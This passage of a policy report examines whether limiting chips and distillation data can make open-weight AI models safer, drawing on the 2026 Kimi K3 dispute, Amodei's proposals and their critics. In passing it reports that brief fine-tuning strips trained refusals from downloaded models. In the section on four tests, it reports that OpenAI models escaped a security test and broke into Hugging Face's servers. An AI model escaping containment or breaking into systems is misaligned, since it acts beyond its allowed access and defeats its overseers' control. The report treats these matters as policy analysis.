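# Restricting Chips and Training Data as a Safety Policy for Open-Weight AI Models

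## What open-weight models are, and what it means to restrict their inputs

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude are closed models, which means the companies keep the parameters private and customers can use the models only through an app or a programming interface. Open-weight models are cheap to use and easy to adapt. They are also hard to control after publication, so officials, companies and researchers have argued over whether governments should restrict them. Some who reject a ban want to limit what developers need to build capable models, chiefly advanced chips and the outputs of stronger models. An input restriction is a rule of this kind, which limits the chips, computing services or data that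 go into a model without restricting the finished model.

### Weights and release

A language model is a neural network, made of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each parameter, or weight, sets the strength of one connection between units. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs, so anyone with a copy of the weights has what the model learned. Kimi K3, the model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that set off the dispute of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Running the model takes far more hardware. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill about twenty of them.

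Many people call these models open-source, which is usually wrong. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) prefers "open-weight" for most public releases because the developers withhold the training code and datasets. Open-source software also normally comes with few conditions, whereas Meta attaches restrictions to Llama. Moonshot's licence for K2, the predecessor of K3, requires any company with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name in its product.

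A downloader cannot rebuild K3 from scratch without the code and data, but does not need to. Moonshot paid for the chips, data and staff to make the model, and the downloader needs only the chips to run it. An input restriction therefore works only on developers who might publish a model in the future, and does very little about a model that has already been published.

The developer also cannot take a release back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues count as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who saved the files can still run them or post them elsewhere. The operator of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas each holder of open weights decides whether to install a new version. Both sides in the 2026 dispute accept that released weights are beyond the developer's control. Nvidia's *Open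 Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter defending open weights, acknowledges this, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same point in a post on Anthropic's website three days later.

Safeguards are also weaker on a downloaded model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the operators of closed models add filters and watch for suspicious use. Someone running a model on their own machines can leave out the filters, and nobody monitors how they use it. A little fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of chosen examples, removes the trained refusals. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May 2026 in which removing them was quick and easy.

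Developers have some defences against harmful fine-tuning. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data resists it about ten times better than protections added after training, according to Bengio and colleagues, though filtering may also remove useful abilities. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned copies for harmful purposes and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. It is uncertain how well such measures hold up against determined attackers, so anyone judging an open release has to consider what the model could do without its safeguards.

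### What goes into a capable model

Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The money goes on chips (or rented time on them), data and specialised staff, and the mix changes from one stage to the next.

Pretraining comes first and builds the model's general ability. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training is a shorter, later stage that shapes the model for tasks. Staff train it further on chosen examples, or reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. Bengio and colleagues say post-training takes a moderate amount of computing power and a great deal of labour, and that pretraining is the stage most sensitive to policies on chips and data. They also find that recent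 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. If so, a limit that mainly affects pretraining covers a smaller part of what makes a model capable than it would have a few years ago.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Engineers commonly estimate the pretraining part as

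C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters at work on each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. On the supply side, ten thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fewer chips mean a smaller model, less data or a longer wait.

The available compute determined the size of A.X K2, a Korean model that is part of a government programme for "sovereign" AI. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team derived a target for total parameters from the FLOP it had available, then chose the model's internal layout to meet that target. The model has 688 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active at a time.

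That gap between total and active parameters comes from a design called mixture of experts. The model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a small part of them for each piece of text. K3 has 896 experts and uses 16, so 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). By the formula, training takes about 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A model of the same total size with every parameter active would need about 27 times as much. An open-weight model's total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to the chips used to train it.

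Algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer can get from a given amount of compute, has also risen over time as methods have improved. Moonshot claims that K3's architecture delivers 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute, a figure that The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* repeats without verifying. If the figure were right, a developer could reach a given level of capability with 40% of the chips it needed before.

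Developers use two kinds of training data. For pretraining, they collect an immense quantity of material from across the internet, then clean it and remove duplicates. They can also use the outputs of a more capable model. In this process, called distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate answers from a stronger one (the teacher) that it could not have found for itself. Distillation can require very little data. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art teacher. Because it needs a teacher that is already better, distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, but it helps others catch up. American companies use it too. Asia Times reported that Thinking Machines Lab started the post-training of its Inkling model with synthetic data from Moonshot's older Kimi K2.5.

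The 2026 proposals focus on chips and model outputs because these inputs are easier to control than skill or pretraining data. Chips are physical goods, which a government can license and sometimes trace. Outputs leave through the teacher company's own servers, where its staff can see accounts, payments and patterns of queries. Skill is in people's heads, and much of the pretraining data is public.

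### Three kinds of rule

Input restrictions, compute thresholds and rules on release act at different points, and public debate runs them together.

The main input restriction in force is the chip export control. Sellers must get a government licence before they send advanced AI chips to certain countries or companies, and in some cases before they let them use the chips elsewhere. US rules grade chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000.

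Controls on inputs do not ban models, though people confuse the two. The Entity List, for example, is a US register of foreign parties that American firms may not supply with specified goods or technology without a licence. Listing a firm restricts exports *to* it but does not stop an American from downloading a public file, as Stout (2026) points out in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. A source in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) said that listing Chinese labs would in effect cut off American access to their models. Stout is right about what a listing restricts, though companies might still avoid a listed firm's model out of caution.

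A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties or licensing requirements on a model or its developer. It identifies models that deserve attention before anyone has tested them. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. This is not a cap, so a developer in Europe may train a model with ten times that amount and publish the weights, provided it meets the duties that apply to models of that size.

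A rule on release governs the finished model. It may ban publication or use outright, or make them depend on a pre-release capability test, which evaluates what the model can do in areas such as cyberattack or biology. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring models to pass safety tests to gain access to the US market. China already requires developers to submit a model to its internet regulator before they offer it to the Chinese public, though that review concerns content.

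The term "export control" can cause confusion because it applies to two kinds of policy. U.S. limits on chip exports keep an input from reaching a developer. In July 2026, Uren reported that Beijing was weighing export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Such a rule would keep a finished model from leaving the country.

Real proposals mix the three. For example, a law can require a capability test for models above a compute threshold, and allow developers to publish only the models that pass.

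### July 2026

Open-weight models had been catching up with closed ones for some time. The usual measure is the frontier lag, the time it takes an open-weight model to reach a level of ability after a closed model does. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. A July report from the UK's AI Security Institute, which Uren cites, put it at four to seven months, depending on the ability measured.

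Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights on the 27th. Uren noted that one independent index of general ability ranked it third among all models and another ranked it second. Moonshot said it still trailed the strongest closed models. American companies were already using Chinese open-weight models because of their price, and K3 revived talk in Washington of stopping them.

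In 2025, according to Axios, the Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List, and the White House had considered an order letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked both plans, but some of them had since left.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's most sophisticated model, in developing K3. He also said Moonshot had used servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips in Thailand, probably for training. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reported his remarks and a warning from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklist. The Chinese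 embassy called the accusation "entirely unfounded", and Moonshot denied distilling other models. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by Just Security, thought Fable had come out too late for distillation from it to have helped K3 much. Both of Kratsios's charges concerned inputs, but several of the remedies under discussion concerned the finished model and the Americans who used it.

The industry letter followed on 24 July, with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. They urged Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to address unlawful copying through targeted legal and commercial measures. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

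Moonshot released the weights on Monday 27 July, as promised. Amodei published his reply the same day. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that governments should keep powerful chips out of authoritarian hands, stop industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two proposals restrict inputs, and the third is a rule on release.

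Talk of bans then faded, at least for a time. The administration backed off after pushback from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which draws on New York Times reporting. The AI framework that the White House presented in August left out open models, Axios reports in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Restrictions on inputs were still possible. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had opened a formal investigation into whether Chinese firms like Moonshot were getting access to advanced American chips, as Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*.

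### Four tests of a coherent policy

Governments defend input restrictions on many grounds, including military rivalry and theft of intellectual property. A restriction can be sound trade or defence policy and still do nothing for the safety of open-weight models. To be coherent as a safety policy, it should pass four tests. This report derives them from how developers build and release models, not from any statute or any of the parties.

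1. It names the harm. Amodei's post separates two: an authoritarian state building stronger AI than the United States, and criminals or terrorists misusing a model for cyber or biological attacks. He says himself that open release is irrelevant to the first. Evidence that a chip control slows the Chinese military is therefore not yet evidence that it makes open weights safer.

2. The input it limits governs the ability that causes the harm. K3 came close to the best closed models on popular benchmarks, yet a British test found its cyber abilities far behind theirs, as The Decoder reported. General ability and dangerous ability can come apart, and a limit on chips might hold back one more than the other.

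3. It reaches the developers whose releases would cause the harm. A dangerous set of weights is equally dangerous whether it comes from Beijing, Seoul or California. Controls on chip exports to China do not touch an American company that publishes its weights.

4. It does not undercut its own aim. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. When the company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, their safeguards blocked the work, and its staff turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, as Uren recounts. A rule meant to reduce the damage from cyberattacks has to count the loss of such tools against whatever it denies the attackers.

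## The case for limiting chips and data instead of banning open models

Nobody can recall published weights, so supporters of input restrictions argue that a government that wants to influence what open-weight models can do has to act earlier, on the chips and model outputs that developers use to build them. People could still download, run and modify whatever developers publish. Dario Amodei is the best-known supporter of this position, but its main argument comes from research that predates the 2026 dispute by more than two years.

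### Why chips are easier to control than weights

In February 2024, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). They compared computing power, or compute, with data, algorithms and skilled people, and concluded that compute would be the easiest for a government to govern because of four properties.

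Large amounts of compute are detectable. A leading AI supercomputer contains tens of thousands of chips, and a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A site of that size needs permits and a large power supply, and most such sites are easy to find on satellite images. But an inspector who finds a data centre still does not know what its owner is training there.

Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it. While one developer is using a chip's capacity, no one else can use it. Published data and algorithms are not excludable, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

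Third, officials can quantify computing power. Chips have measurable speed, memory and bandwidth, so a regulator who knows what is in a cluster can work out whether its owner could train a model of a given size.

Lastly, very few firms make advanced chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and it depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so new suppliers cannot appear quickly.

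Sastry and colleagues rated each input, and the finished model, on the four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

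The trained model does fairly well on two rows of the table: few organisations can build a frontier model, and a developer that keeps the weights private can decide who uses them. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control.

The paper also explained why rules on the use of models would not be enough. Running one copy of a trained model may take only a few dozen chips, so no authority can find every copy, and thieves might steal even the weights of closed models. A single user could also do great damage with relatively little computing, for example by designing a pathogen and circulating the design. The paper cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, which regulates the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

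They did not propose chip limits as a replacement for rules on open release, and they disagreed among themselves about which policies were desirable. They warned that better algorithms and hardware would weaken any limit on compute, that specialised models trained with little compute could be dangerous, and that controls would give their targets a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain. They also said that compute governance works less well on small deployments, especially when the weights are freely available. Critics raised most of these points again in 2026.

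### Amodei's post

In his July post on Anthropic's website, Amodei says the company has never wanted to ban open-weight models as a category. He calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. He agrees with the industry letter that open weights widen access to AI, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

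He then describes two fears. The main one is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat of this kind, though not the only one. This fear doesn't depend on whether the government publishes its models. He suggests that the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

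His secondary fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they act on aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may well add to these risks, whatever country they come from, because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them.

Amodei argues that banning American companies from using Chinese models would address neither fear. The Chinese army does not need American customers, and people who would use a model for an attack are unlikely to be running legitimate US businesses. He proposes three other measures.

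1. *Chip controls.* The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling and on workarounds. The reasoning depends on scaling laws, which are observed regularities in how a model's performance improves as its developer adds compute, data and parameters. China can make only a limited number of advanced chips itself. If more compute produces more capable models, Amodei argues, China cannot overtake the United States without American chips.

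2. *Action against industrial-scale distillation.* Training a model on a stronger model's outputs takes much less compute than training from scratch, so a developer with too few chips can use it to get around part of the chip limit. Amodei says distillation cannot bring China level with the United States but can bring it within a few months. He wants policies to deter it, without specifying them. A footnote that the marketing trade site PPC Land describes explains why he wants the government involved. Anthropic bans accounts that distil its models, but often identifies them only after much of the copying is done, and the operators use large numbers of fake accounts.

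3. *Mandatory safety tests.* Developers of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to test them for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei says the tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might, because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

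Amodei prefers testing partly because he doubts the letter's safety claims. Its signatories wrote that openness helps researchers develop safeguards and that defenders need models comparable to attackers'. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that produced Covid-19 vaccines. He wants to settle such questions by testing.

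### Which measure answers which fear

Amodei calls chip controls the most direct way to stop an authoritarian state from getting ahead. He says they also help indirectly against misuse, because they hamper the training of models outside US jurisdiction. He defends action against distillation as a way to stop China from evading the chip controls, so its main purpose is also to keep an authoritarian state from getting ahead. He says the best measure against misuse is to test models directly.

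Both of his input restrictions are therefore mainly about state power, while the measure he relies on most to make open-weight models safer is a rule on release. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya makes a related criticism in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). The firm points out that Anthropic sells its models to the US government for defence, so Anthropic objects to powerful AI being in the wrong state's hands. The firm concludes that this may be right as American policy, "but it is not a safety argument".

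Chip controls could reduce misuse by weakening or delaying Chinese open-weight models, which would leave attackers with less to download. But Amodei mentions this effect only in passing and doesn't estimate its size. Preventing misuse is also harder than preventing a Chinese lead, because the controls would have to keep published models below the level at which they become dangerous, not just keep Chinese models behind American ones.

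Suppose an American company builds a closed model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If Chinese developers are eight months behind and publish their models, amateurs can download one with the same ability eight months later. US government evaluators found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In July they judged GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, comparable overall to an American model released about six months before it. A government could consider a gap of that size a success in its competition with China, but the same dangerous ability could still become public within a year.

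Amodei opposes banning open models as a category, but his testing proposal, combined with an earlier one, could stop the release of a particular model. In his July post, he does not say what should happen to a model that fails testing. In a June essay, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein quotes in Lawfare, Amodei wrote that officials should be able to stop or discourage the deployment of any frontier model that outside assessors judge too dangerous, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. For an open-weight model, blocking deployment would presumably mean forbidding publication of the weights.

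### Khawam on where export controls can work

The legal writer Joe Khawam reaches a similar conclusion about chips by examining the limits of export law. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) begins with an order about closed models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

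The order took effect immediately because customers reached the models through a service that Anthropic controlled. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, according to the National Law Review. If Anthropic had already published the weights, closing the service would not have cut anyone off.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at particular chokepoints, such as the supply of computing power and services that help users customise models, according to a summary in the Dog Shirt Daily newsletter *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*. Controls on the weights face legal and practical obstacles, and he expects open-weight models to stay widely available whatever the United States does.

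Access to computing power matters most before release, when the developer trains the model, but customisation can happen afterwards. A government can regulate a company that adapts a downloaded model for a foreign client, because the company has staff and contracts even though the model is public. Khawam's argument therefore allows some controls after release, provided they apply to a service and not to the model file. These controls would not stop users who can customise a model themselves.

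The Commerce Department had already recognised the difficulty of controlling published weights. When it wrote export rules for the weights of advanced models in January 2025, it left out open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open one, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Restricting those closed models would achieve little, because people could download a better open one.

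The law firm Mishcon de Reya also thinks that computing power is the only realistic thing to control, because chips, unlike software, are scarce and traceable. One can accept this without sharing Amodei's view of China. Khawam and the law firm explain where a control could work, but this leaves open whether a government should impose one and on whom.

### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with cheap open ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic's refusal to sign the industry letter led critics to accuse it of using safety to protect its business. The most prominent was David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI czar. He wrote that leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", according to PPC Land. Mark Zuckerberg,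 Meta's chief executive, warned more generally that curbs on Chinese AI risked "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint treats the remark as veiled criticism of Anthropic.

Amodei admits that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says "that has never been my goal". He also points out that he described the same two fears six months earlier, before Kimi K3 existed, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

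This answers the accusation that he wants a ban, but Anthropic could still benefit from the measures he does support. Chip controls would slow the Chinese developers whose low prices threaten its sales. Action against distillation would protect the outputs of its models. Mishcon de Reya notes that a rich frontier lab can absorb the cost of mandatory testing more easily than a small open-source team can.

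Amodei proposes exempting less capable models to answer the objection about testing. The law firm calls this a genuine attempt to meet the objection and the right structure, but says AI labs should not set the threshold alone. Only a high threshold would spare small developers the costs of testing, and it would still cover a developer like Moonshot, whose models compete most closely with Anthropic's.

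Critics also say Anthropic lacks credibility on distillation. Axios notes that the company paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books, and it now objects when others train on its outputs without permission. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it has no bearing on whether distillation weakens chip controls.

Commercial interest does not fully explain who took which side, since Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models and both signed the letter. The signatories had their own interests too. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has described China as a potential $50 billion market for his company, and Zuckerberg's position protects Meta's work on open-weight models, as the column in Mint observes. Almost everyone in the dispute stands to gain from their own proposals, so motive is a weak guide to which proposals would work and a better reason to have someone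 else set the thresholds and run the tests.

### What has to be true

The case for chip controls depends on computing power determining the abilities that people fear. The Mint columnist objects that Amodei relies on a six-year-old paper for the scaling laws. The columnist accepts that more computing power still broadly produces more capable AI, but argues that Chinese companies have made up for a shortage of chips with more efficient methods. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that scaling laws predict a model's general performance well but are less reliable for particular tasks, which would include finding software flaws or designing a virus.

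The case for limiting chips also depends on China remaining short of them. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, writes that Beijing favours open weights because it lags the United States in computing power, which suggests that the shortage is real. But a worse shortage could give Chinese developers more reason to publish their models, which would be a problem for supporters of chip controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes that chips are a permanent chokepoint, citing better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market.

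If distillation contributes as much as Amodei believes, chip controls will not be enough unless companies can also detect distillation in time. Anthropic's footnote implies that they often cannot do so now.

Controls on exports to China do not affect American and European developers, so for them the position depends entirely on testing. Testing would cover Chinese developers too if Beijing agreed to it. If Beijing refused, chip controls would be the main protection left against dangerous Chinese open-weight models, and that protection would have to come mostly from the indirect effect that Amodei mentions in passing.

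That effect is mostly a delay. A later release reduces harm only if defenders use the extra time, for example to repair software or prepare vaccines. Biology is the hardest case for this argument. Amodei himself says a defence against an engineered virus would take several years at best, whereas the current gap between American and Chinese models is well under a year.

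## The case that limits on inputs are a ban by another route, or do not work

Critics make two objections to input restrictions. One is that the restrictions would work too well, because if only a few companies can get the chips and data to build a capable model, the freedom to publish weights is useless to everyone else and power concentrates in those companies. The other is that developers find ways around the restrictions, which therefore prevent little despite their high cost. People often make both objections at once, and mix them with objections to a ban on open-weight models that the US government had not formally proposed. The two best-known protests of July 2026 were mostly about such a ban.

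### The two July letters

On 22 July the Little Tech Association, a new group for small American technology companies, wrote to Michael Kratsios at the White House and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The group asked the administration not to cut American developers off from open-weight models available abroad, including Chinese ones. AI Central counts 179 startups behind the letter. According to Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026), the group argues that losing access would stifle competition, entrench incumbents and act as a tax on intelligence. Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban* reports that Suhail Doshi, a member who founded the startup Particle, predicted a ban would make "hundreds of companies" close at once and would be great for Anthropic.

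The first of the association's five principles would leave American developers free to publish weights unless the government shows that publication itself creates a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough. Another would let federal agencies set stricter requirements for models that foreign adversaries control and that are used in government systems or critical infrastructure. The startups also argued that the government should concentrate on measures it can observe and enforce, because published weights cross borders at almost no cost. Supporters of chip controls make much the same argument, but Exame mentions no demand about chips.

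The industry letter followed two days later. Nvidia and the other signatories opposed premature restrictions on open models. They asked policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They also defended distillation as a normal technique, the only part of the letter that surprised Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. Amodei endorsed their request for targeted measures against unlawful copying.

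Nvidia's letter does not mention chip exports. The word "chips" appears once, in a passage on competition between suppliers. The letter does not name China either, as Schütte points out in *KI-Hammer bei Anthropic* (2026). The list of signatories had grown from 25 to more than 270 by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The additions in the August copy include Amazon, SpaceX and the chipmakers AMD and Intel. A company could sign the letter and still favour chip controls, so the number of signatories is not evidence of opposition to them.

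Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling chips to China. It also gains from open weights wherever they come from, because every company that runs its own copy of a model needs hardware. Stout describes the general strategy, in which a firm helps make a complementary product cheap to increase demand for its own. Nvidia would therefore have reason to defend open weights even if it had given up on the Chinese market. Jensen Huang had praised Chinese open models before the letter appeared, and had once said that "China will win the AI race", according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia's letter does not mention exports, but that does not mean the company accepts the controls.

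### If the limits work

David Sacks comes closest to saying that input restrictions are a hidden ban. Schütte reports that Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulation step by step, so that each restriction sounds moderate but the result amounts to a ban. Sacks had already told Axios that the United States would win with a "pro-export vision", and that the danger was "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture" (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg made much the same complaint about curbs on Chinese AI.

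Sacks's charge is most convincing when applied to Amodei's three measures together. Chip controls slow the Chinese developers who publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Action against distillation removes a cheap way to catch up. Mandatory tests could stop the release of some remaining models. There may then be no open model left near the frontier, even though nobody has banned open weights. For a startup that wants to download one, it makes no difference whether the government prevented the model's training or its publication.

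The best reply is that none of Amodei's measures rations chips to American companies. Meta or Microsoft could still buy as many as it can afford, train a model and publish the weights if the model passes any required tests. Most organisations already cannot afford to train a leading model, whatever the export rules are. The government could also pay for startups and universities to use more computing power while restricting exports to China, so the industry letter's main request on computing is compatible with chip controls.

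This reply is weaker for the rest of the world. A control confined to China leaves a Korean or French developer free to buy chips, but a worldwide cap may not. In January 2025 the US government issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and capped the computing power that companies could supply to some of them. It withdrew the rule that May. Had the caps lasted, they would have limited developers in countries that threatened nobody. Such developers already have less access to computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered graphics processors for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in large clusters of these processors, and China has about 15%.

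Some of the criticism is about other kinds of regulation rather than limits on chips or data. In August Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones and cede leadership in open models to other countries. That warning applies to a testing rule that is harder for open models to pass than for closed ones. It is a weaker objection to export controls, which apply to Chinese developers whether or not they publish their weights.

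### If the limits fail

*You Can't Export-Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, argues that Washington overrates hardware. As open-weight models spread, the group argues, it matters less whether an adversary can get computing power and more whether companies secure and monitor the systems they run. It expects AI security to resemble fraud prevention, where firms constantly watch for abuse, rather than efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

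Stout, who works there, calls the chip restrictions "expensive speed bumps". He cites a study by Ernest Liu and colleagues of the "China Rule", a 2007 American export control. Imports of the targeted goods fell in the short term, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. Stout expects the same with AI chips. He writes that Chinese chips may be a generation behind, but that China has abundant electricity and can use weaker chips in larger numbers. He worries more that firms around the world will come to depend on Chinese hardware and software.

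Chatham House adds that the value of AI increasingly comes from using smaller models, which takes fewer advanced chips. It also says the controls burden allies, because the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan all supply parts of the chip industry and have to plan around American rules that keep changing. President Trump relaxed controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, and put a 25% tariff on them, while Congress was pushing for tighter controls.

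Whether the controls have failed depends on what they were for. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told podcast interviewer Wiblin that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about their goal. DeepSeek's models show that the controls failed if the goal was to stop China from building any capable model. If the goal was to keep China behind, the relevant comparison is with what Chinese companies would have built with as many chips as they wanted. Chatham House accepts that the controls do limit Chinese companies' computing power.

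The argument from better methods also depends on the goal, and it is stronger against chip controls as a safety policy for open weights than as a policy towards China. Suppose an American laboratory has ten times the chips of a Chinese one, and new methods available to both make every chip three times as productive each year. The American laboratory keeps its tenfold advantage, but after a little over two years the Chinese laboratory can use the chips it already has to train a model that only the American one could train at the start. The same pattern holds with other numbers, as long as both sides can use the same methods. In this example, the controls preserve a lasting lead over a military rival, but they delay the point at which criminals could download a dangerous model by only about two years.

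A supporter can also answer that the United States has never applied the controls consistently, so their record shows what half-hearted enforcement achieves. This answer has some merit. Gomes describes an August 2025 arrangement under which Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to China if they gave the US government 15% of the revenue. But anyone who proposes chip controls has to expect governments to keep making such deals.

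### Can one critic hold both objections?

In their strongest forms, the objections contradict each other. If developers can easily get around the limits, they will keep building and publishing models, and no small group of firms will gain control. If a small group does gain control because its rivals lack chips, the limits have succeeded in restricting those rivals.

Stout comes close to making both objections in one article, but against different policies. He says that a ban on open models would give a few American firms "a legally protected moat", and that chip controls would only slow China down. These claims are consistent because law-abiding American companies would obey a ban on Chinese models, while Chinese laboratories would keep looking for chips.

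He also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, who describes China's open-weight strategy as partly "an unintended byproduct of US export controls". If Ball is right, the controls have so far encouraged open releases rather than acting as a hidden ban.

Moderate versions of the two objections can both be true, because a control may hold back some developers much more than others. A large company with state support can buy smuggled chips, rent servers abroad or wait for domestic suppliers, while a university in a poor country can do none of these. A broad control might therefore delay its target a little and shut out many people it was not meant to affect. The effects can also differ over time, as they did under the China Rule, when imports fell before local research caught up.

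This combined objection depends on evidence that a rule restricts people it isn't aimed at. It would have been strong against the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports to whole countries, but it is much weaker against a control limited to China. Narrower rules and subsidised computing for those outside the frontier companies would answer much of it.

Adding other controls when chip controls fail can concentrate power over AI further. Chatham House wants governments to add compute thresholds, identity checks on cloud customers and limits on the queries people can run, because getting round several barriers is harder than getting round one. But someone has to decide who may pass each barrier, so critics who fear that a few firms and governments will control AI have more reason to object to this package than to chip controls alone.

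### Moving the risk elsewhere

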